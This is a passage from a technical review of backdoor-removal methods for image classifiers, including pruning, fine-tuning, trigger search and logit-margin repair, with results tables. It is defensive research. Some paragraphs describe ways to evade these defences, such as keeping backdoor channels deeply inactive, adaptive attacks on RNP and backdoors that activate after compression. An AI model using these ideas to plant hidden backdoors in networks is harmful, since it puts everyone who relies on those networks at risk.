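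Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so ANP approximates it. For each batch, the defender draws $\delta$ and $\xi$ at random from the allowed range, moves each by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips both to that range. The defender then takes one optimisation step on the mask while holding $\delta$ and $\xi$ fixed. After 2,000 rounds, the defender prunes every channel with a mask value below 0.2. This took Wu and Wang about four minutes on a ResNet-18 with 500 clean images, two and a half times as long as fine-tuning. They reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and lost 1.47 points of clean accuracy on average.

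Scaling a filter's weights and bias by the same factor has no effect when batch normalisation follows, because the normalisation divides the factor out. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale $\gamma_c$ and bias $\beta_c$ of the batch normalisation layer, and apply the mask in that layer too. They leave the bias unmasked to protect clean accuracy, so a pruned channel still sends the constant $\max(0,\beta_c)$ to the next layer. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) notes that most pruning methods avoid applying the mask directly to the network's weights.

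Taking more steps on the inner problem can improve or worsen the mask, depending on the disturbance budget. Against Blend with a small budget of 0.1, increasing the number of inner steps from one to ten reduced the ASR after pruning from 65.19% to 0.90%. With the usual budget of 0.4, the same increase raised the ASR from 0.46% to 31.34%, even though ANP pruned more channels (296 instead of 233). According to Wu and Wang, a strong enough disturbance makes many channels look sensitive, including ones unrelated to the backdoor. ANP therefore needs a disturbance strong enough to activate the backdoor without making most other channels look sensitive too.

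### Why a disturbed network drifts towards the target class

Wu and Wang first perturbed three ResNet-18 networks without pruning them: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-aware backdoor. At every perturbation budget, the backdoored networks misclassified more clean images than the clean network did. They assigned most of these misclassified images to the target class, even though no image carried a trigger.

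This happens because some channels output almost nothing on clean images. Suppose such a channel receives a weighted input of 1.0 on a clean image and has a bias of −1.1. The sum is negative, so ReLU returns zero. With a budget of 0.4, the input can grow to 1.4 and the bias can shrink to −0.66, so the channel outputs 0.74. If it is a backdoor channel, the later layers respond to that output as they would to the trigger and favour the target class. This raises the loss efficiently, because a single change pushes every image towards one class and about 90% of CIFAR-10 images belong to other classes.

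The same arithmetic suggests a limit that Wu and Wang do not discuss. If the bias in this example were −3, the disturbance could raise the sum to at most 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, and the channel would stay inactive. If the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no budget below 1 can make the sum positive. Only changes in earlier layers, which alter the channel's input, could then activate it. An attacker who keeps the sums in backdoor channels far below zero on clean images might therefore keep ANP from finding those channels.

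The backdoor itself evidently causes the drift, at least on this architecture and for these three attacks. Unequal class sizes were another possible cause, since a network might predict the largest class more often when disturbed. To plant the BadNets backdoor, Wu and Wang had moved 5% of every other class into the target class, which left it with 7,250 images and the others with 4,750 each. They therefore trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, with genuine extra images of the target class. Under disturbance, its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted the target class much less often than the backdoored network did. A network with a SIG backdoor also drifted to the target class, even though that attack changes no labels and leaves the classes equal in size.

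### Adversarial Weight Masking

The drift depends on having enough clean images. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, repeated the experiment with only ten images and found that the disturbed network spread its predictions fairly evenly over the classes. ANP's inner problem has two free numbers per channel, or 9,620 for a ResNet-18. A plausible reason for the even spread is that so many numbers can be adjusted in many ways to misclassify ten images without involving the backdoor.

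Chai and Chen designed AWM for a defender with as little as one image per class. She disturbs the images instead of the weights, and adds the same pattern $\Delta$ to all of them. A fixed trigger is also one pattern that causes errors on many images, so a search for the most harmful shared pattern may find the trigger, or something with a similar effect. AWM's objective is

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\;\alpha\,L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\theta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L\big(f(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta),y\big)+\gamma\,\|m\|_1$$

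where $L$ is again averaged over the clean set, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the defender chooses, and $\|\Delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. Chai and Chen set the limit $\tau$ at 1,000, which they describe as enough to change a 16 × 16 patch significantly. The Trojan watermark in their tests measures only about 115, so the limit leaves a lot of room.

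The mask also differs from ANP's in having one value for every weight ($d$ in total) instead of one for every channel. Chai and Chen argue that removing a whole channel from a small network does too much damage, because the channel also carries information needed to classify clean images. They also leave out the final threshold, so the defender has no cut-off to choose. The mask stays soft, which means a weight can end up at, say, 30% of its original size. The last term of the objective is a sparsity penalty on every weight the defender keeps, which pushes the mask towards zero wherever the other two terms do not counteract it.

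In each round the defender sets $\Delta$ back to zero, takes ten steps that raise the loss and rescales $\Delta$ if it exceeds the limit. She then takes ten steps on the mask. (The signs in the paper's printed algorithm are the wrong way round: followed literally, it would lower the loss in the inner step and raise it in the outer one.)

Chai and Chen added the three changes to ANP one at a time. The averages below come from their results for five attacks on a ResNet-18 with ten clean images. Before repair, clean accuracy was about 88%.

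| Method, with ten clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| ANP with a soft mask on every weight | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| The same, disturbing the images instead of the weights | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Full AWM, with the sparsity penalty | 75.1% | 9.8% |

Chai and Chen consider an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 a complete success for the defence, evidently because they count the target class's own images. The ASRs in the last three rows are therefore all close to the best possible.

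The soft mask accounts for most of the drop in ASR. This is surprising, because Chai and Chen introduced it to help with small networks and the shared pattern to help with small clean sets. The shared pattern mainly protected accuracy, adding 6 to 14 points in each of the five attacks. The sparsity penalty did less and lowered accuracy in four of the five attacks.

AWM's success with so few images is also surprising, because it masks every weight and so has to set millions of values, whereas Wu and Wang attributed ANP's low data needs to its small number of mask values. AWM may need little data because a mask can only shrink existing weights, which leaves less room for overfitting than fine-tuning does. Even so, AWM's one-shot repairs lower accuracy by about 13 points.

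Dunnett and colleagues criticise the sparsity penalty because it does not account for the size of the network. With $\gamma=10^{-8}$, one of the settings in the paper, keeping every weight adds 0.11 to the objective for a network with 11 million weights and 0.01 for a network with one million. A defender who changes networks may therefore have to tune $\gamma$ again.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

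RNP reaches its mask by damaging the network first. In the unlearning step, Li and colleagues train the network to get its clean images wrong:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)$$

Training can change every weight and stops when accuracy on the clean set falls to the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This usually takes 5 to 15 passes through 500 images. The training is expected to erase the ordinary task and leave the backdoor largely intact.

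The recovery step tries to restore accuracy on the same clean images. It holds the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ fixed and adjusts only a mask with one value per channel:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;L\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),y\big)$$

Li and colleagues then prune the channels whose mask values fall below a threshold. They prune the original network, with weights $\theta$, rather than the damaged copy, so the remaining channels keep their original weights. They raise the threshold until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points.

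According to Li and colleagues, the recovery step repurposes backdoor channels to make up for lost clean features, and this drives their mask values down. It is hard to see why the optimiser would lower the mask value of a channel that was helping. Dunnett and colleagues connect the low values to the damaged network's tendency to answer with the target class, which Li and colleagues also report. A mask value cannot rise above 1, so recovery cannot strengthen any channel and can only weaken those that cause wrong answers. For example, suppose that for a picture of a dog the damaged network gives "dog" a score of 1 and the target class a score of 3, with the 3 coming from one backdoor channel. Lowering that channel's mask value to 0.2 reduces the target's score to 0.6, so the network answers "dog".

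This also helps explain why the two steps have to work at different scales. If recovery could change every weight, it could undo the unlearning, and the backdoor would survive. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of weight-level and channel-level steps on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. When both steps changed individual weights, or both changed whole channels, the backdoor's response was almost unaffected. Unlearning by channel and recovering by weight weakened it in the deep layers but not in the earlier ones. Only unlearning by weight and recovering by channel removed it.

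They also tested leaving out one of the steps. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, for a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images.

| | BadNets | SIG | Clean-label | Dynamic | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.40% / 100% | 94.59% / 90.86% | 94.84% / 100% | 91.36% / 99.97% | 94.67% / 100% |
| Recovery without unlearning | 93.39% / 100% | 94.57% / 90.61% | 93.84% / 100% | 91.26% / 99.85% | 94.41% / 100% |
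| Pruning without recovery | 40.5% / 0% | 29.49% / 0.38% | 11.82% / 0.44% | 31.2% / 0% | 18.23% / 7.52% |
| Full RNP | 92.22% / 0.20% | 94.62% / 0.43% | 91.92% / 8.87% | 90.18% / 15.24% | 90.93% / 1.80% |

Recovery without unlearning, which learns a mask on the original network from clean images alone, left the BadNets attack success rate at 100% and hardly affected the other backdoors. Wu and Wang had found the same when they tested ANP without its perturbation step, so two groups agree that the clean loss alone is not enough to remove a backdoor.

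To prune without recovery, Li and colleagues reversed the rule and removed the channels that had changed least during unlearning, because they expected only clean channels to change much. This cut clean accuracy to 40.5% for BadNets and to 11.82% for the clean-label attack. They interpret the low ASRs as evidence that the backdoor channels were among those removed. But a badly damaged network can have a low ASR anyway, so the low ASRs are weak evidence of which channels carried the backdoor.

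Another variant replaced unlearning with training on the wrong labels that the damaged network had predicted. It worked about as well as RNP against SIG, but it left an ASR of 76.06% against Dynamic and reduced clean accuracy to 80.58% against BadNets. How the defender damages the network therefore affects the results, even when the wrong labels are the same.

### What the methods assume about separability

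ANP and RNP can only keep or delete a whole channel, even one that serves both the clean task and the backdoor. AWM can reduce individual weights, so it could in principle repair such a channel. Its advantage over ANP with ten images fits this idea, but Chai and Chen introduced the finer mask and dropped the threshold together, so either change could be responsible.

Of the three methods, ANP has the most direct test of its central assumption, because Wu and Wang measured the drift itself and ruled out class size as the cause. The test shows that disturbing weights can activate a backdoor, but not that every sensitive channel belongs to one. Clean networks also make mistakes when their weights are disturbed, and Wu and Wang suspect that ANP gives low mask values to some unrelated channels late in the optimisation.

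AWM is based on the assumption that the pattern it finds can substitute for the trigger. Chai and Chen consider this highly likely, but in their main experiments they test it only by whether the repair works. A more direct test would be to add the pattern to images and see whether the backdoored network assigns them to the target class. Because AWM estimates only one pattern at a time, Chai and Chen also tried to defeat it by planting three triggers in one network, and they report that it still removed the backdoors. Restarting the pattern from zero in each round may help AWM find different triggers in turn.

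RNP's assumption has two parts, with different evidence for each. The first is that the damaged network favours the target class. Dunnett and colleagues object that Li and colleagues support this with a few images of the network's internal activity and do not check it across varied settings. In a somewhat broader test in the RNP paper's appendix, Li and colleagues guessed the target class from the damaged network's most common answer and were right every time for ten attacks. This supports the bias for a range of triggers, but not for a range of networks.

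The second part is that unlearning leaves the backdoor channels largely unchanged, and here later measurements point the other way. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness*, made two copies of a backdoored PreActResNet-18. They trained one to fail on clean images and the other to fail on triggered images, which makes it forget the backdoor. For each channel $k$ they added up how far its weights had moved:

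$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big|$$

Lin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between how much channels moved in one copy and how much they moved in the other for BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet. If clean unlearning spared the backdoor, the channels that moved most in one copy should have moved little in the other. Unlearning on clean images barely altered the channels' activity on clean images but increased it on triggered ones. Their explanation is that the quickest way to ruin clean accuracy is to increase the backdoor channels' activity until it overwhelms that of the other channels.

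*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning* (2024) describes a similar effect. Unlearning on clean images changed two neurons in the network's final layer far more than the others, so the method marks them as suspicious. Backdoor neurons also became more responsive to the trigger after unlearning.

The correlation may arise simply because a channel with a large influence on the network's output would probably change a lot in either kind of unlearning. Lin and colleagues also looked only at the last convolutional layer, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Still, their finding fits the failed ablation, in which pruning the least-changed channels ruined the network. The finding is a weaker objection to RNP as a whole, because the recovery step only needs the backdoor's behaviour to survive unlearning, and backdoor channels with a stronger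 effect should be easier to find with the mask.

Lin and colleagues also expect some overlap between the clean and backdoor tasks. Their repair method zeroes only the weights that changed most within the suspicious channels, because those channels may also contribute to clean accuracy. This assumption is closer to the one behind AWM than to the one behind RNP.

The three papers also differ on where in the network a mask works best. Wu and Wang reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% in a small network for handwritten digits by pruning two of its 48 convolutional channels. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer that follows left an ASR of 4.42% and reduced accuracy much more. Chai and Chen placed AWM's mask on one layer of a small VGG network at a time. The ASR was 3.34% with the mask on the first layer and 60.19% on the sixth, which was the last. Li and colleagues, however, got better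 results with RNP on a ResNet-18 from the last block of layers than from the first, with an ASR of 6.50% against 9.98% and a clean accuracy of 93.61% against 73.37%.

These results do not show which layers matter most, because the studies used different networks and attacks as well as different methods. The results may all be correct, since the trigger's signal has to pass through many layers to reach the output and a defender can interrupt it at more than one. If so, a successful repair shows that the pruned channels were necessary to the backdoor, but other channels may have been just as necessary.

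An attacker who knows about RNP can try to make the clean and backdoor tasks harder to separate. Li and colleagues built such an attack by disturbing the backdoor channels that RNP had identified and then training the network further on clean images. ANP reduced the attack's ASR only from 73.36% to 54.01%, while RNP reduced it to 18.09%.

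## Repair methods that do not rely on pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network and leaves the rest unchanged. Most other repairs keep every channel and retrain the weights, and a few add a component that suppresses the backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, an enlarged edition of the 2022 benchmark, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) divide repairs of a trained network into tuning and structure modification, which includes pruning. The boundary is blurred, since they count Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, as tuning, while Dunnett and colleagues call it a pruning approach.

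### Plain fine-tuning

In plain fine-tuning, the defender continues ordinary training on her clean images and lets every weight change:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Let $L$ be the average loss on the clean set. Liu and colleagues had already noted that a channel that is silent on clean images receives no gradient. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, suggest a broader reason why fine-tuning can fail. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so $L$ is small and fine-tuning changes the weights little.

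Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images only reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.71% to 82.22% in a PreActResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. The weights of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer barely changed in magnitude, and filters that react to the trigger received no larger gradients than the others. More data helped only a little, with an ASR of 87.98% for 500 clean images and 77.20% for 5,000.

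*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) connects fine-tuning's failure to remove some backdoors to the poisoning rate. The paper compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the final linear layer. On a ResNet-18, both methods removed BadNets, Blend and SSBA backdoors when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data. At 1%, the BadNets attack success rate was still 99.83% after fine-tuning and 100% after linear probing.

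Min and colleagues' explanation concerns the features, the numbers that enter the final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed their own cluster in a plot of the features, so the final layer could separate them from real images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed. Such plots can distort distances, but Min and colleagues also tested the idea by forcing the features to change. They gave the final layer random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network. Over eight cases with poisoning rates of 1% or 0.5%, this left an average ASR of 15.11%, compared with 90.91% for linear probing. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points more than with linear probing.

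However, fine-tuning can fail even when the poisoning rate is high. Zhu and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data, and after fine-tuning the ASR was still 90.04% for SSBA and 82.22% for Blend. The two groups used different versions of ResNet-18 and differed in other settings, and it is unclear which difference matters.

### Fine-tuning that moves the weights further

Zhu and colleagues found that filters that react strongly to the trigger tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore disturbs the weights before each training step, and disturbs large weights the most:

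$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\; L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

$T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, and $\rho$ is the budget for the disturbance $\epsilon$. The approximate solution moves each weight $\theta_i$ in proportion to $\theta_i^2 g_i$, where $g_i$ is its gradient. If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, the larger one moves a hundred times as far. The defender computes a new gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. ANP also computes a harmful disturbance, but uses it to decide which channels to prune.

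FT-SAM reduced the Blend ASR to 4.91%. Over ten attacks, its average ASR was 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version on networks trained with poisoning rates of 5% or less and got weaker results, with an average ASR of 22.09%.

The link between large weights and the backdoor may also fail. Li, Jiang and Yi had found that backdoor filters can be small in DFST and LIRA, two attacks that Zhu and colleagues did not test. Dunnett and colleagues warn that the budget limits each disturbance but not the total change, so the weights can drift far from their starting values.

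Feature shift tuning (FST), the method Min and colleagues propose, starts from their experiment with the random final layer. The defender replaces the final layer's weights $w$ with random ones and trains the whole network, with a penalty for returning to the old weights $w^{ori}$:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\; L\big(f(x;\theta,w),y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{ori}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w^{ori}\|_2$$

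In this formula $\theta$ covers only the layers before the final one. The inner product is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones. The earlier layers have to produce different features to classify clean images with different final weights. The constraint fixes the length of $w$, because otherwise training could keep lowering the penalty by making $w$ longer in the opposite direction.

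Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The penalty was essential there, since training with a random final layer but no penalty left an average ASR of 43.90%. It mattered much less for a Swin Transformer, which compares image patches with each other instead of sliding filters over the image. The Swin Transformer's ASR on Tiny ImageNet was 0.19% with the penalty and 1.90% without it. Its accuracy fell from 85.22% to about 80% in both cases, a much larger drop than on CIFAR-10.

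### Training against a fine-tuned copy

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, and then trains the other, the student, to resemble it. As Dunnett and colleagues describe the method, the two networks are compared through attention maps, which add up the activity of all channels at each position:

$$A_l=\sum_c |a_{l,c}|^p,\qquad \min_{\theta_S}\; L(\theta_S)+\lambda\sum_l\left\|\frac{A_l^T}{\|A_l^T\|_2}-\frac{A_l^S}{\|A_l^S\|_2}\right\|_2$$

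Here $a_{l,c}$ is the output of channel $c$ in layer $l$, $p$ is greater than 1, and $T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and the student. The second term is averaged over the clean images.

Dunnett and colleagues object that the method depends on the teacher being free of the backdoor. If fine-tuning has not removed it, it is unclear why copying the teacher should remove it from the student. Like fine-tuning, the loss also misses channels that are inactive on clean images, because they add nothing to either attention map.

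The results of Zhu and colleagues partly support the objection. Plain fine-tuning left ASRs above 90% against LF and SSBA, while NAD left 75.47% and 70.77%. But against the Input-aware attack, NAD reduced the ASR to 10.43%, compared with 65.85% for fine-tuning alone. A student can evidently be repaired more fully than the results of fine-tuning alone would suggest.

### Searching for the trigger

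Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger before repairing anything. For every class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $\delta$ and a pixel mask $m$ that turn clean images into members of that class:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The last term keeps the changed area small. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need an unusually small mask, and the defender looks for a class whose mask is much smaller than the others. The defender can then repair the network in two ways. Zhu and colleagues describe retraining it to give the true label when the reconstructed trigger is present. Dunnett and colleagues describe pruning, where the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and deletes the neurons near the output that react most.

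Both repairs depend on the search. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report exactly the same accuracy and ASR before and after Neural Cleanse for LF, SSBA and WaNet, presumably because no class stood out. A search for a small patch may miss these triggers because they cover the whole image, but this cannot fully explain the result, since the method reduced the SSBA ASR from 97.69% to 0.26% on Tiny ImageNet. The search also runs once for each class, which makes Neural Cleanse slow when there are many classes, so Dunnett and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10.

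Adversarial unlearning combines the search and the repair. In implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), the defender looks for one small change $\delta$ that causes errors on all her clean images, and trains the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

AWM, described earlier, searches for a shared pattern in much the same way but can only shrink weights, whereas I-BAU can change them freely. A simple alternation between the two steps is unstable, because the search rarely finds the best $\delta$. I-BAU therefore adds a correction to the gradient:

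$$\nabla_\theta L+(\nabla_\theta\delta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta L$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\delta$ is how the best pattern would shift if the weights changed. If the search had found a true maximum within the limit, $\nabla_\delta L$ would be zero and the correction would disappear. Dunnett and colleagues warn that estimating this term from a small clean set can cause overfitting.

I-BAU worked well on small images but poorly on larger ones in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 5.73% on CIFAR-10 but 60.54% on Tiny ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the search becomes harder as the number of pixels grows.

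Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) searches for a separate change to each image. Many small changes can fool a network without having anything to do with a backdoor, so SAU looks for ones that fool both the network under repair, $\theta$, and the original backdoored network, $\theta_0$, in the same way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+L\big(f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big)$$

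The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the two networks' outputs differ. The defender then trains on clean images while lowering the probability of the wrong class on the altered ones. Lowering that probability does not directly reward the true class, so a low ASR after SAU need not mean that triggered images are classified correctly again.

### Filtering and clipping channels

Two methods leave all the original weights as they are and add something to the network, which puts them close to pruning. Neural Polarizer inserts a layer near the end of the network that multiplies each channel by a learned number. This resembles a mask on a single layer. To train it, the defender alters each clean image to push it towards a suspected target class $\tilde y$, and then minimises

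$$\lambda_1 L(x,y)-\lambda_2\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda_3 L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta,y)$$

over the numbers in the new layer. The first term protects clean accuracy, the second discourages the suspected class, and the third rewards a confident return to the true class. The defender usually doesn't know the target class, so the method uses the network's second choice for each image. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the paper proposing Neural Polarizer does not measure how often this guess is right.

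Activation clipping, which Dunnett and colleagues discuss under the name MM-BD, gives each channel an upper bound $b_c$ and replaces its output $a'_c$ with $\min(a'_c,b_c)$. The idea is that triggers cause unusually large activations. The defender makes the bounds as low as she can without changing the network's answers on clean images:

$$\min_b\;\|f_b(x)-f(x)\|^2+\lambda\|b\|_2$$

The first term is averaged over the clean images. If none of them activates a channel, its bound can fall to zero, which has the same effect as pruning the channel. If a channel serves both the clean task and the backdoor, clipping can keep the range of activations that clean images use and cut off the rest, whereas pruning would remove the whole channel. Clipping offers no protection if the trigger works through activations of ordinary size. Dunnett and colleagues add that the method's paper does not report recovery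 accuracy.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) combines fine-tuning with a small amount of pruning. Its method, LMR, works on the logits, the scores that a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities.

The defender first finds the target class $t$ much as Li and colleagues had with RNP, by checking which class an unlearned copy of the network favours. She then trains the original network with three losses, where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

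$$L_{\text{SCE}}=\mathbf 1\{y\ne t\}\,L(f_\theta(x),y)$$

$$L_{\text{DSC}}=\mathbf 1\{y\ne t\}\,\Big[z_t-\max_{j\ne t}z_j+m_1\Big]_+ \qquad L_{\text{CM}}=\Big[\max_{j\ne y}z_j-z_y+m_2\Big]_+$$

The defender minimises $L_{\text{SCE}}+\alpha L_{\text{DSC}}+\beta L_{\text{CM}}$, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, until the network's accuracy on clean images of the target class is close to chance. $L_{\text{SCE}}$ is the ordinary loss without the images of the target class. $L_{\text{DSC}}$ requires the target class to trail the leading class by at least $m_1=3$ on all other images, and $L_{\text{CM}}$ requires the true class to lead by at least $m_2=0.5$.

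Pruning comes next. Each feature $j$ entering the final layer has a weight $W_{t,j}$ for the target class, and its score is the amount by which that weight changed during training:

$$s_j=\big|W^{(1)}_{t,j}-W^{(0)}_{t,j}\big|$$

The defender disconnects the highest-scoring features from all classes, then fine-tunes on all her clean images so that the network can recognise the target class again. The pruning is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during fine-tuning.

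The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proves that the margin $m_1$ blocks the trigger if the margin exceeds the advantage the trigger can give the target class. A defender cannot measure that advantage. In the supplement's example, the target class typically trailed by 6 to 8 on clean images before the repair, and the trigger still overcame the gap, so a margin of 3 did not meet the proof's condition. The repair evidently worked because training also reduced the trigger's effect on the features.

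On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LMR reduced the average attack success rate over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, while accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. Magnitude-based pruning left an average success rate of 3.42%, and RNP left 13.56%, mostly because it failed against DFST. The results were closer on a ResNet-34 trained on 12 ImageNet classes, with averages of 0.68% for LMR, 0.95% for magnitude-based pruning and 1.39% for RNP. Yang and colleagues took the defender's clean images from the test set, which may make the accuracy figures slightly too high.

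The supplement extends the tests to other architectures. Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy, ASR and recovery accuracy after LMR. VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 are convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, while ViT is a transformer trained on the 12 ImageNet classes. All the ASRs were above 86% before the repair.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.16% / 1.06% / 89.98% | 89.62% / 1.61% / 87.63% | 93.75% / 0.27% / 94.00% |
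| Blend | 92.20% / 0.30% / 70.70% | – | 94.00% / 0.91% / 67.58% |
| WaNet | 91.72% / 0.49% / 86.13% | 90.94% / 0.52% / 86.91% | 93.83% / 0.45% / 92.92% |
| LIRA | 89.62% / 0.59% / 89.55% | 89.06% / 0.46% / 88.77% | 91.33% / 0.18% / 90.33% |

LMR stopped the attack in every case, but the repair was incomplete for Blend. The ViT classified 94% of clean images correctly but only 67.58% of images with the Blend trigger, even though it almost never chose the target class. The supplement's recovery figures also seem to include images of the target class. It prints identical Blend figures for VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits those for MobileNet-V2.

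Yang and colleagues claim in a conference abstract that most existing methods fail to generalise to transformers. They leave this claim out of the published paper's abstract and compare LMR with other methods only on convolutional networks. Min and colleagues provide some independent evidence from tests on a Swin Transformer. I-BAU left an average ASR of 75.02% (calculated from the rows of their table, which gives the average as 70.02%), and the simplified FT-SAM left 58.47%. They could not run ANP because its code works on batch normalisation layers. Their own method, FST, did work in 2023, so the claim holds for several earlier methods but not all.

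It is also unclear how much pruning contributes to LMR, because the paper's ablation varies only the losses. With a low learning rate and a BadNets backdoor on a ResNet-18, the ASR was 92.70% with the ordinary loss and 0.69% with all three new losses together and $m_1=10$.

Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network. In one ResNet-18, the ASR was 0.40% before compression and 99.99% after the user pruned half of it by weight size. Applying LMR before pruning kept the ASR after pruning to 1.54%. Pruning to save computation can therefore activate a backdoor if the attacker has planned for it.

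### What pruning gains and loses

Pruning can leave most of the network unchanged, while fine-tuning can alter every weight. Of the repairs that Wu and colleagues list for a trained network, only CLP, a pruning method, requires nothing except the network itself. It also involves no retraining. But pruning is not always faster. With 500 clean images, Yang and colleagues measured about 30 seconds for RNP, another pruning method, and 22.2 seconds for LMR, which does not prune.

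The main drawback of pruning is that the network learns nothing new. Zhu and colleagues tested SIG and the clean-label attack by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 without changing labels. This put the trigger on every training image of the target class, so the network was never trained on that class without it. Clean accuracy was only about 84.5% before any repair. ANP left it at 83.87% for SIG and 82.55% for the clean-label attack, whereas plain fine-tuning raised it to over 90% in both cases.

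Fine-tuning after pruning can lower ASR more than either step alone. Against Blend, ASR was 99.31% after the pruning step of Fine-Pruning, 82.22% after fine-tuning alone, and 8.32% after both. One plausible reason is that pruning had lowered accuracy to 81.25%, so fine-tuning started from a higher loss and moved the weights further.

Fine-tuning can also undo part of a repair. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned networks that they had already pruned with ANP, the ASR rose from 26.38% to 63.33% for LF and from 16.18% to 35.46% for SSBA. When they used FT-SAM instead of plain fine-tuning, the ASR fell to 4.00% for LF and 4.16% for SSBA.

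## Controlled tests across attack types

To measure how much the attack matters, an experimenter must vary only the attack, keeping the network, the training images and the defender's clean set the same. Li and colleagues came close to this in 2023 when they compared RNP with four other repair methods. They planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and gave every method 500 clean images. They also planted five of the backdoors in ResNet-34 networks trained on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

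### Twelve attacks on one architecture

Every attack targeted class 0. The poisoning rate was 8% for SIG, clean-label and feature collision, and 10% for the others. The 12 attacks included DFST, which changes an image's style; LIRA, which learns a barely visible trigger; AWP, which slightly alters the weights of a trained network; and Adaptive-Blend, a version of Blend designed to evade defences.

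The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for nine of the attacks, followed by averages over all 12.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 15.11% | 1.20% | 15.50% | 0.53% | 0.20% |
| Blend | 100% | 68.22% | 10.92% | 1.62% | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 24.38% | 13.17% | 23.12% | 15.20% | 8.87% |
| Dynamic | 99.97% | 41.73% | 13.60% | 18.74% | 9.20% | 15.24% |
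| WaNet | 99.10% | 68.92% | 17.46% | 23.18% | 13.14% | 10.98% |
| Feature collision | 100% | 98.45% | 36.07% | 17.93% | 74.75% | 1.80% |
| DFST | 100% | 88.78% | 12.70% | 25.58% | 10.80% | 4.61% |
| LIRA | 100% | 87.78% | 32.12% | 51.33% | 20.25% | 13.51% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 71.86% | 85.22% | 18.51% | 33.38% | 23.71% | 1.09% |
| Average ASR, all 12 | 96.34% | 56.45% | 13.65% | 21.77% | 14.25% | 5.03% |
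| Average clean accuracy, all 12 | 93.54% | 85.75% | 88.10% | 88.07% | 90.64% | 92.40% |

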